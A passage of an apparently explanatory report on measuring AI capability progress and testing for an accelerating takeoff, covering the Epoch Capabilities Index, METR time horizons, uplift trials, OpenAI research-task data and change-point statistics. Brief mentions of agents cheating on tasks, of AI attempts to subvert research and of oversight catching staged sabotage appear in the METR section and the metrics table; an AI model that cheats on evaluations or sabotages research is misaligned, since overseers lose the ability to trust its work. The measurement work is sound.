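For a question with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 2, a model with θ = 1 has an 18% chance of answering correctly, because the number inside σ is 1.5 × (1 − 2) = −1.5. A model with θ = 2 has a 50% chance, and one with θ = 3 has an 82% chance.

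Nobody knows θ, *a* or *b* beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the observed pattern of right and wrong answers. The scale is arbitrary because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixed one question of medium difficulty at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, then rescaled the scores so that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. If those two models were 2 units of θ apart, each unit would be worth 10 points.

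The same formula works for whole benchmarks, with the percentage score in place of the probability. Near saturation, when models get nearly everything right, one more correct answer raises the index much more than it does at middling scores. Suppose a 100-question benchmark has *a* = 1.5, and one unit of θ is worth 10 points on the index. A model that gets 51 questions right instead of 50 gains about 0.3 points. A model that gets 99 right instead of 98 gains 4.7 points, about four months of progress at 14 points a year. A perfect score would imply infinite ability unless other benchmarks, or a penalty on extreme estimates, limited the estimate.

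Near the top of the scale, mistakes in the answer key affect the score as much as the model's ability does. If two of the 100 official answers are wrong, an excellent model scores 98 and appears to have stopped improving. For another index, Epoch AI corrected for ceilings like this one and for lucky guesses. It subtracted the guessing rate from each score, then divided by the difference between the highest achievable score and the guessing rate. With a guessing rate of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

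Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues, and the usual remedy is to add harder ones. But every addition changes old scores, because the computer fits all the abilities and difficulties together. Suppose two of Marlow's models both scored 98% on the old benchmark, so the index rated them equal. On a new benchmark with *a* = 1, they score 20% and 50%. The new results alone put them 1.4 units apart, or 14 points, and the combined fit will put them somewhere between 0 and 14 points apart. The lab's measured rate of progress between the two models therefore changes, even though the models are the same. If one of them also anchors the scale, every other model's score changes as well. A yearly gain is therefore meaningful only when both scores come from the same edition of the index.

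### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a similar S-shaped curve, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans instead of inferring it from the models' answers. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on every task six times, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

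Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours, and the number inside σ falls by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. Its chance of completing a 1-hour task, two doublings below the horizon, is σ(1.2), or 77%. Its chance on a 16-hour task is 23%. Its 80% horizon is about 48 minutes, so any criterion based on time horizons has to specify the success rate it uses.

The four hours in a 4-hour horizon are the time people need for the tasks, and agents usually finish faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also describe people new to the project. An engineer who already knows the code may need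 much less time, so a 4-hour horizon can correspond to less than four hours of that engineer's normal work.

METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure in January. It increased the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. It also moved the tests to Inspect, open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute. The move changed the results only slightly, but the new tasks changed them more. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 214 minutes. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, so the change in the test made progress look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

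Version 1.1 had little room from the start to measure more capable agents. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Once an agent succeeds on almost every task, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, and its position depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Longer tasks are expensive to make. Timing three people on one 160-hour task would take 480 hours of paid work, and some of them might fail.

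METR addressed this in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

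The trend matters more than any single horizon for testing a takeoff, and it seems to be more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, whereas an error that grows with task length would change it. This could happen if METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler could not check. The choice of tasks is a bigger worry, since version 1.1 alone shortened the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth.

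### What the uplift trials found

Capability tests can't show whether AI is making researchers faster, and the researchers' own impressions may be wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now long out of date, but the result still shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

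When METR repeated the exercise with newer tools, it found a speedup instead of a slowdown, the uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 mentioned earlier. METR thinks that range is probably too low because some developers refused to take part, or held back particular tasks, to avoid the risk of having to work without AI where it would help most. Suppose a developer has ten 10-hour tasks, and AI makes five of them three times as fast and does nothing for the other five. All ten would take 67 hours with AI instead of 100, an uplift of 1.5. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will measure an uplift of 1.

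The way people use agents caused a second problem. A developer who used to finish one task in 2 hours might now run three agents side by side and finish three tasks in 3 hours. Each task takes 50% longer, even though output per hour has doubled. METR concluded that this kind of trial had become unreliable and began looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of agents' transcripts. A trial could avoid both problems if it assigned whole weeks to work with or without AI and counted finished projects, but few labs would give up their agents for weeks at a time.

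That leaves surveys, such as Anthropic's polls of its staff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* points out that even if staff exaggerate, the growth in their answers is informative unless the exaggeration is growing too. This is a reasonable use of surveys if the company asks similar staff the same question each time.

### OpenAI's record of real research tasks

The best public data on AI's share of the work come from OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete, without human help, the tasks that researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

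These figures come from real jobs, so they are more relevant than benchmark scores, but they are harder to compare over time because the tasks aren't the same every month. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The effect could be large, because agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for running finished models. In a workload of only those two jobs, increasing monitoring's share from 10% to 40% would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%, even if the agents got no better at either. Changes in delegation could also hide improvement, if researchers hand over harder problems as they come to trust the agents. OpenAI could correct for such changes by running each new agent on a fixed sample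 of old tasks.

The classification also adds some uncertainty. In OpenAI's earlier report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and tasks with an unclear outcome were left out. Those were probably most often the vague and open-ended ones. People had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months, so a success rate that includes human help would look much higher than the November figures.

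Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that METR's chart exaggerates what AI can do in a real lab. The horizon is clearly shorter on OpenAI's tasks. A curve drawn through OpenAI's two October success rates crosses 50% at a little over two hours, far below the 16 hours at which METR's tasks became too short. It is less clear that the horizon is also growing more slowly. Naam finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. But a curve drawn in the same rough way for March crosses 50% at a little under one hour, so the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months. Neither calculation should be given much weight yet, because two points are very few to fit a curve to and the mix of tasks changed.

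### Fourteen metrics for automated research

OpenAI's figures cover part of a wider proposal by Chan and colleagues, who in March 2026 set out fourteen metrics for how far AI has automated AI research, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work. Labs and outside groups now publish some of the information needed for most of these metrics, though often only a small part.

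| Type | Metric | Public reporting by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | AI's scores on AI research tasks | Yes, by labs and METR |
| Experiment | The same tasks for people, AI and mixed teams | In part, through METR's trials |
| Experiment | Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Related tests only |
| Experiment | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Yes, by several labs |
| Experiment | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed score | Outside estimates |
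| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Yes, by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | No regular figures apparent |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time | In part, by OpenAI |
| Operations | Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | No regular figures apparent |
| Operations | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Single incidents, without a rate |
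| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Outside estimates of numbers |
| Organisation | Computing power by type of use | Outside estimates; agent use at OpenAI |
| Organisation | Computing as a share of research spending | In part; OpenAI compares agent use with labour costs |
| Organisation | What AI may do without human approval | No regular figures apparent |

OpenAI's staff survey improves on asking people how much faster they feel. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. Choosing between two resources makes people think about what the agents replace, although nobody in the survey had to give anything up. The article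 also reports that the company's leading models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI's own estimate was 14 points a year since late 2024. Because the periods and the data differ, the 2.4-point gap does not show that progress accelerated.

Metrics on decisions and oversight are the least reported, and are among those companies have most reason to keep private. Chan and colleagues suggest that labs could report some of them confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry totals. The most useful missing figure for dating a takeoff may be how a lab divides its computing power. If the lab's own agents use a growing share while customers' use grows more slowly, AI is probably doing more of the research, and the company's general growth can't explain the shift.

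Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete set would not show how much the remaining human steps slow progress. Suppose Marlow has automated 19 of the 20 steps in a research project, but the last one, choosing the direction, still takes a person a month. The automated share is 95%, yet progress has barely sped up. When AI takes over the last step, the share rises by only five points, while the time for a project might fall from a month to a few days. Anyone who relies on the automated share also needs to track how long the slowest human step takes.

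### The bias towards tasks a computer can check

Nearly all the capability measures so far depend on automatic scoring, which is cheap and consistent but leaves out work whose quality is a matter of judgement. Labs also need automatic scoring for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Models therefore get the most practice on the tasks that are easiest to test, so a benchmark can overstate general progress even if none of its questions have leaked into the training data. Epoch AI gives this caveat about its own finding of faster progress, which came from measures concentrated in programming and mathematics.

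METR designed its early tasks to be tidy. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that METR rated them for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. The longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

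The newest models still have this weakness. Newsroom America reports that METR, in its November update, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the top scores on its capability index.

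How much this matters depends on the claim. Much AI research is checkable, since a training method either lowers a model's error or doesn't, so progress on tidy tasks alone could speed up that research. The bias is more serious for any stage at which AI replaces researchers entirely, because AI would then have to decide which experiments should get the available chips. A criterion for such a stage needs some tasks that people grade without knowing whether a person or a model did the work. Human grading is slow and graders disagree, so the results of these tasks will be noisier and will probably arrive later.

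### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public measures also lag because labs use their best models internally before they release them. A constant delay would only shift the public series later, but a changing delay distorts the rate of progress it shows. Suppose Marlow's internal models gain a steady 15 points a year, but its delay before release grows from two months to five over the year. The public then sees only nine months of progress in twelve, a gain of about 11 points, and might conclude that the lab was slowing down. If the delay shrank the next year, the public would see progress speed up even though the lab's internal rate had not changed.

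The estimated speed-up at Anthropic depended on which models were included. Mowshowitz reports that one of the company's model reports put the recent rate of progress at about 1.7 times the earlier rate, and that the figure was about 1.9 once the estimate included newer internal models. An evaluator needs the lab's permission to test those models, and usually its consent to publish the results. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment, but METR had the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can at least see where they have to take METR's word. To measure pace, though, an evaluator needs to publish only each internal model's score and the date the lab first had the model.

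## Fixing the baseline and the decision rule before the data arrive

Even with every model's score and date, an observer must calculate a rate of progress and compare it with an earlier one. In the data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026. Whether that 15-point gain counts as an acceleration depends on which earlier rate it is compared with.

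| Comparison | Points a year | Ratio to the latest year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | 0.3 | about 45 times as fast |
| Models without reasoning, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 2.5 times as fast |
| The trend from September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 | 1.1 times as fast |
| February to December 2024 | 20 | 0.7 times as fast |

Every row uses the same data, and an analyst who has already seen the scores could give a defensible reason for choosing any row.

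### The garden of forking paths

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains how researchers can run a single analysis in good faith and still find a pattern that isn't there. The paper represents a test as T(*y*; φ), where *y* is the data and φ (phi) stands for all the analyst's choices, such as which cases to exclude. If the analyst fixes φ beforehand, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so. If φ depends on the data, the test becomes T(*y*; φ(*y*)), and the true rate is higher. This can happen without "fishing", which means running many tests and reporting the best one.

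In their example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a maths test about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher runs only one test in either case but has two chances to confirm the theory.

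The same thing can happen with a takeoff. If only Marlow's largest models improve faster, an analyst may say that a takeoff would show up first in the models with the most computing power. If only its small models do, the analyst may say that AI researchers would start with experiments that need little computing power.

Gelman and Loken object to taking a significance test at face value when the hypothesis was refined after looking at the data, though not to the refining itself. They add that the problem is much smaller when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. A tenfold acceleration would show up under any reasonable method. But Epoch AI's trend since September 2024 rests on 13 models, and the 90% interval for the latest one, Claude Fable 5, spans more than 6 points, or over five months of progress. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1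 to 2.9 depending on the analysis choices, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### Choices that change the measured pace

At least seven choices can change the result, and an analyst should make all of them before the test period starts:

- When the baseline starts and ends. The table above shows how much this can matter.
- Which developers count. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, but Bot Mutiny reports that it fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. The industry's best score sped up once, because Anthropic was catching up with a pace that OpenAI had already set.
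- Whether unreleased models count. METR's estimate for Anthropic was higher with them.
- Which date each model gets. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the months in which three unreleased Anthropic models finished training, since they have no release dates. Mixing the two kinds of date can create an acceleration. If Marlow gains 15 points a year and releases each model three months after training, the step from a released model to an unreleased one trained a year later looks like 15 points in nine months, or 20 a year.
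- Which index, and which edition of it. Todd wrote that outsiders thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was on trend on the ECI, while Anthropic's own version implied about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader replied that both judgements used the same Anthropic data. If so, the difference came from how people had drawn the trend.
- Which scale, linear or logarithmic.
- How to treat variants. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 on the ECI and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, a gap worth more than two months of progress. Aigazine reports that Epoch AI changed its method to take each model's best result across settings.

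With only two options for each choice, there are already 128 possible analyses. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models several ways. Without the Mythos models, the recent trend was about 35 points a year, against 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. (Anthropic's version of the index has its own scale, so these rates aren't comparable with Epoch AI's 14.)

An analyst who has no good reason to prefer one option can commit to running them all and publishing every result. Epoch AI did much of this in its April 2026 study of acceleration. It prepared the data in four ways and found that its broad conclusions held in all four. It also chose beforehand to judge each curve mainly by how well it predicted the next six months.

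### Slow years and years that already include AI

A baseline is unfair if it comes from unusual years. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no model beat its ECI score until Claude 3 Opus did, by 0.3 points, almost a year later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a record run. A baseline taken from that year would make almost any later progress look like a takeoff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged a milder version of this problem in its own work, warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

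A recent baseline has the opposite fault, because AI was already helping with the research. If Marlow would gain 10 points a year without AI, gained 14 in the baseline years with some help from AI, and now gains 21, its progress is 1.5 times the baseline but 2.1 times what it would be without AI. A test for a change of pace should use 1.5. The 2.1 figure measures AI's total contribution, and calculating it requires an estimate of how much the lab would have gained without AI.

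If progress had already sped up by late 2025, Epoch AI's baseline of 14 points a year includes part of the acceleration it is supposed to help detect. This may have happened. A line through the first seven record scores in its trend, up to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, rises by about 13 points a year, while a line from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 rises by about 18. But the only reason to split the data at October is that METR had already split Anthropic's data there, so this comparison is itself a forking path. It is weak evidence by itself, but it is a reason to test the idea on new models.

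### Scores that change after publication

Statistical agencies revise figures such as GDP for years after first publishing them, and economists call each dated edition of the data a vintage. A capability index also has vintages, because adding a benchmark changes old scores.

The ECI's scale makes some of these revisions hard to notice, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 stay at 130 and 150 and only the other scores move. For example, the index might first put those two models 2 units of ability apart and a later model 1.2 units above GPT-5, at 162. If new benchmark results then reduce the gap between the two fixed models to 1.6 units, each unit becomes 12.5 points instead of 10, and the later model moves to 165. Measured progress since GPT-5 rises by a quarter, from 12 points to 15, although nobody has learned anything new about the later model.

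Anyone running a test should therefore save the scores, their uncertainty intervals, the underlying benchmark results and the code on the day the test begins and again on the day it ends. Readers can then work out how much of any apparent speed-up comes from new models and how much from revised scores for old ones.

### A specimen criterion

The following criterion for "sustained acceleration" is an illustration, and none of the organisations it names has agreed to it.

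1. Measure: the highest score so far on the ECI, in the edition of 1 September 2026.
2. Baseline: 14 points a year, as Epoch AI estimated in September 2026.
3. Cut-off: a straight line through the new record-setting models rises by at least 21 points a year, or 1.5 times the baseline.
4. Sample: at least four record-setting models from at least two developers.
5. Duration: any six months that end by 31 December 2028.
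6. Certainty: the lower end of the slope's 95% confidence interval is above 14.
7. Missing data: the judge ignores any model without a score.
8. Judge: Epoch AI.

It contains all the parts a criterion needs, but it would still work badly.

The September edition has no scores for models released in 2027, so the judge would have to use a later one. In that edition, the old slope might be 12 or 16 instead of 14. The judge should recalculate the baseline from whichever edition supplies the new scores.

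A single large jump can look like a faster trend. For example, if progress runs at the usual 14 points a year except for a one-off jump of 7 points halfway through the year, the best-fit straight line through six models evenly spaced over that year rises by 23 points a year, which is above the cut-off. Requiring a faster gain in each half of the year would prevent this, because a single jump can raise the gain in only one half.

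A developer could add records to the sample by releasing small variants. GPT-5 Pro, for example, set a record by beating GPT-5 by 0.3 points. If a record had to beat the previous one by a full point, three of the 13 models in Epoch AI's trend would drop out. Requiring records from more than one developer could also cause the test to miss a real acceleration. OpenAI set every record from 11 December 2025 until the end of May 2026, so the claim of acceleration would have failed however fast scores were rising.

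The industry's best score can start rising faster even if no developer has sped up. If one lab gains 10 points a year and a weaker lab gains 20, the best score rises twice as fast once the second lab overtakes the first. The judge should therefore compare each developer with its own past rate of progress.

Allowing "any six months" gives the claimant several chances to pass. If steady progress has a 5% chance of passing by luck in one half-year, it has a 19% chance of passing at least once in four. Six months is also too short to measure the slope precisely. Record-setting models have typically landed about 1.2 points from Epoch AI's line. With that much scatter, four models spread over six months give a slope with a margin of error of about 13 points a year either way. A measured slope of 21 could then mean a true slope anywhere from 8 to 34, so it would fail the certainty clause. Six models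 spread over a year cut the margin to about 4 points.

**Certainty.** The clause treats the baseline as exact and doesn't specify which uncertainty to include. Epoch AI re-estimates the index 500 times from resampled data, and its interval for the yearly rate comes only from those estimates. Its prediction bands also include the scatter of models around the line. A test of acceleration needs to account for both sources of uncertainty in both slopes.

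Labs choose which models outsiders can test, so the available scores may leave out the strongest model of the year. The judge should check whether a plausible score for an untested model would change the verdict.

Epoch AI is not an ideal judge, because it produces the index and its decisions about revisions could settle the result. A lab would be a worse choice. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a private version of the same report, found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

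The repaired version is longer:

1. Measure: the highest ECI score among publicly released models, dated by release. A record counts only if it beats the last one by at least 1 point.
2. Baseline: the slope from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026, under the same rules and from the same edition of the index as the new scores.
3. Cut-off: the slope for the test period is at least 1.5 times the baseline. In each half of the period, the highest score also rises by at least 1.25 times what the baseline implies for six months.
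4. Sample: at least five records. At least two developers' own best scores rise at least 1.25 times as fast as they did in the baseline period.
5. Duration: 1 January to 31 December 2027.
6. Certainty: the ratio of the slopes is above 1 in at least 95% of re-estimates that include both uncertain scores and scatter around the line.
7. Missing data: the verdict is "undetermined" if there are fewer than five records, or if a plausible score for an untested model would change the result.
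8. Judge: RAND, a policy research organisation, using data that Epoch AI has archived, by 31 March 2028.

This version will miss some real accelerations, such as one that starts in September 2027 or one that stays inside a single lab. It also tests only whether progress became faster, not why.

### What forecasting questions teach about wording

Forecasting sites have to write rules that strangers will accept years later. In 2020 Metaculus, one of the largest such sites, asked when the first "weakly general" AI system would appear. To qualify, a single system had to pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award. It also had to do well on questions about ambiguous pronouns and on the maths section of the SAT, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

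Forecasters have argued over what would satisfy these criteria, even though they looked concrete. The Loebner competition last took place in 2019, so someone has to decide what would have won it. Language models became good enough at the pronoun and maths tests years ago, but AI companies have little reason to spend money showing that the same system can learn an old video game. A system might therefore qualify long before anyone demonstrates it, and the date of the milestone would depend on when someone ran the test.

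A rule should therefore name a replacement for any outside contest or data source it relies on, and use tests that someone already has a reason to run. It also needs outcomes other than yes and no. Metaculus can resolve a question as ambiguous when the facts are unclear, or annul it when the facts are clear but the question's wording is not. Without those options, a judge has to answer yes or no even when a question is too badly worded for either answer to be right.

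Sarma and colleagues want governments to set concrete triggers for reconsidering their plans, and suggest the point at which AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. That is better than "takeoff has begun", but AI could reach half of the tasks, half of the working hours and half of the research budget years apart. They also note that the field has few resolved forecasts to check anyone's record against. Badly worded questions make that shortage worse, since a question that never resolves can't be used to judge the people who answered it.

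### When the registered measure stops working

If a test runs for a year or more, its benchmarks may saturate before it ends. Benzinga reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. The decision rule should define saturation in advance, for example as when the best model scores above 95% on more than half the benchmarks in the index.

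It should also name a successor, and the two measures should overlap for several months. If two models are 10 points apart on the old index and 25 on the new one, one old point is worth 2.5 new ones. A judge would want at least five models that have taken both tests, all from the middle of both scales, because the old index understates the gaps between models near its ceiling. The judge can then recalculate the baseline on the new scale. If too few models have taken both tests, the new measure needs its own baseline, and the timing restarts.

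If a test saturates before a criterion is met, the result for that criterion should be "undetermined", because the test can no longer register improvement and its scores would look the same whether progress had stopped or doubled. A criterion met before saturation stays met.

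## Finding a change of pace in past data

A rule fixed in advance applies only to data that arrive later. To find out whether progress has already sped up, an analyst has to use scores that everyone has seen. Economists have worked on this problem since 1960. They test for a change point, a date when the process behind a series changes.

### Testing a date named beforehand

The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, compares one straight line through the whole series with two separate lines, one for each side of a chosen date *T*. A single equation covers both cases:

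*y* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *D* × [*c* + *d* × (*t* − *T*)] + error

Here *y* is the score, *t* is time, and *D* is 0 before *T* and 1 afterwards. The level term, *c*, is a one-off jump at *T*. The slope term, *d*, is a lasting change in the rate of progress. If nothing changed at *T*, both are zero.

Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the steps. The analyst fits one line, squares its errors and adds them up to get SSR₁, then does the same with two lines to get SSR₂. With *n* data points and *k* coefficients per line (two here, a level and a slope), the test statistic is

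*F* = [(SSR₁ − SSR₂) / *k*] ÷ [SSR₂ / (*n* − 2*k*)].

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so *F* measures whether the improvement is bigger than chance would produce.

Epoch AI's data from September 2026 contain 13 record scores on its capabilities index, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fitting one line to them leaves an SSR of 14.7. Fitting two lines, split at the end of October 2025, leaves 10.5, so *F* is 1.8. With 13 points, a steady series would produce an *F* above 4.26 only 5% of the time, so 1.8 is no evidence of a break. The result is sensitive to a single model, GPT-5 Pro, which came out on 7 October. Moving the split to the start of that month puts GPT-5 Pro on the second line and raises *F* to 3.8, which is still below the cut-off.

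The test is much weaker when the assumed break date is wrong. In one of Zivot's simulations, with 200 observations, the slope tripled halfway through. *F* was 374 at the right date but only 11 when Zivot tested for a break a quarter of the way through. In another simulation, the slope drifted at random and never broke, yet *F* at the midpoint was 80. A large *F* therefore shows that a single line doesn't fit the whole series, but the pace may have changed gradually.

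### Searching for the date

Usually nobody named a date beforehand. The analyst can run the Chow test at every possible date and keep the largest result, but each extra date is another chance for noise to look like a break. The cut-off has to rise to compensate. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives the corrected 5% cut-offs for *k* × *F*:

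| Dates searched | One coefficient | Two coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| The midpoint only | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 20% of the series | 6.40 | 9.13 |
| Middle 40% | 7.47 | 10.34 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

The ordinary cut-offs for a single date are 3.84 and 5.99. The top row is slightly lower only because Andrews estimated the table by simulation. Analysts usually search the middle 70% of the series, since a line fitted to the few points at either end is unreliable. For one coefficient, that search raises the cut-off from 3.84 to 8.68. (Zivot's notes give 8.85, from Andrews's original 1993 table, which used a tenth as many simulations.) An analyst who did this search but kept the 3.84 cut-off would find a break in a steady series about a third of the time.

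The 13 record scores show how this happens. Among all the splits that leave at least three models on each side, the one just before GPT-5 Pro gives the largest statistic, a *k* × *F* of 7.6. That is above the ordinary critical value of 5.99 but well below Andrews's 11.72. The slope rises from 14 to 18 points a year, but the fitted lines look suspicious because the second starts 1.7 points below the first, and a series of records cannot fall. The apparent break is probably due in large part to GPT-5 Pro, which barely beat the previous record.

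Andrews's table assumes a large sample and explanatory variables without a trend, so it is only a rough guide for 13 points with calendar time as the variable. A better cut-off comes from simulating thousands of steady series with the same dates and scatter, running the whole search on each, and taking the value that only 5% of them exceed.

### Several breaks, and lines that join

A series can change pace more than once. AI progress may have sped up in 2024 and again in late 2025, and a search for a single break would probably find only the larger change. In 1998 the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method for finding several breaks. The analyst sets a minimum length for each segment and calculates the SSR of every possible segment. A computer then combines the segments to find the best division with one break, with two, and so on. Searching for another break lowers the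 SSR even when no further break exists, so the analyst accepts one only if the SSR falls by more than the search would be likely to produce by chance.

Eighteen models have set records on the Epoch index since GPT-4 in March 2023. That gives only 171 possible segments, so the calculation is easy, but the data are sparse. If each segment needs at least five models, the series can have at most two breaks, and each slope would then be estimated from about six models.

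Another approach is to draw lines that bend but have to meet, and to choose the number of bends by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = *n* × ln(SSR/*n*) + *p* × ln(*n*)

Here *p* is the number of quantities the analyst estimates, including the date of any bend. A lower BIC is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with *p*. For the 13 records, a straight line has a BIC of 6.7. The best pair of joined lines bends in late October 2025 and has a slightly worse BIC of 7.4. Allowing a jump as well as a bend lowers the BIC to 6.5, which is practically the same as the straight line's. The industry's best scores up to June 2026 therefore show no clear second break. METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns a different series and could still be right.

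Fitting a trend with lines that have to meet can also give a misleading date. In an earlier analysis, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. It dated a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. The first reasoning models are the likely cause, but they appeared only in September 2024, five months after the break in the index. A jump in scores that September may explain the early date, because lines that have to meet would then tend to bend months too early. In the September 2026 data, a line through the record-setting reasoning models starts nearly 5 points above the line for other models and is about 8 points a year steeper. If extended backwards, it meets the other line around February 2024.

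### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study, the most thorough so far, covered four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

The choice of models can create an apparent speed-up, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

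- only models that beat every earlier score
- only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day, which stays flat until a new record
- a daily score that rises in a straight line from one record to the next.

The last version guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each version of each measure.

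| Curve | Formula for the score | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for reasoning models | Constant for each type of model |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet, chosen by BIC | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
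| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises as fast as *p* dictates |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at the date *t*₀ |

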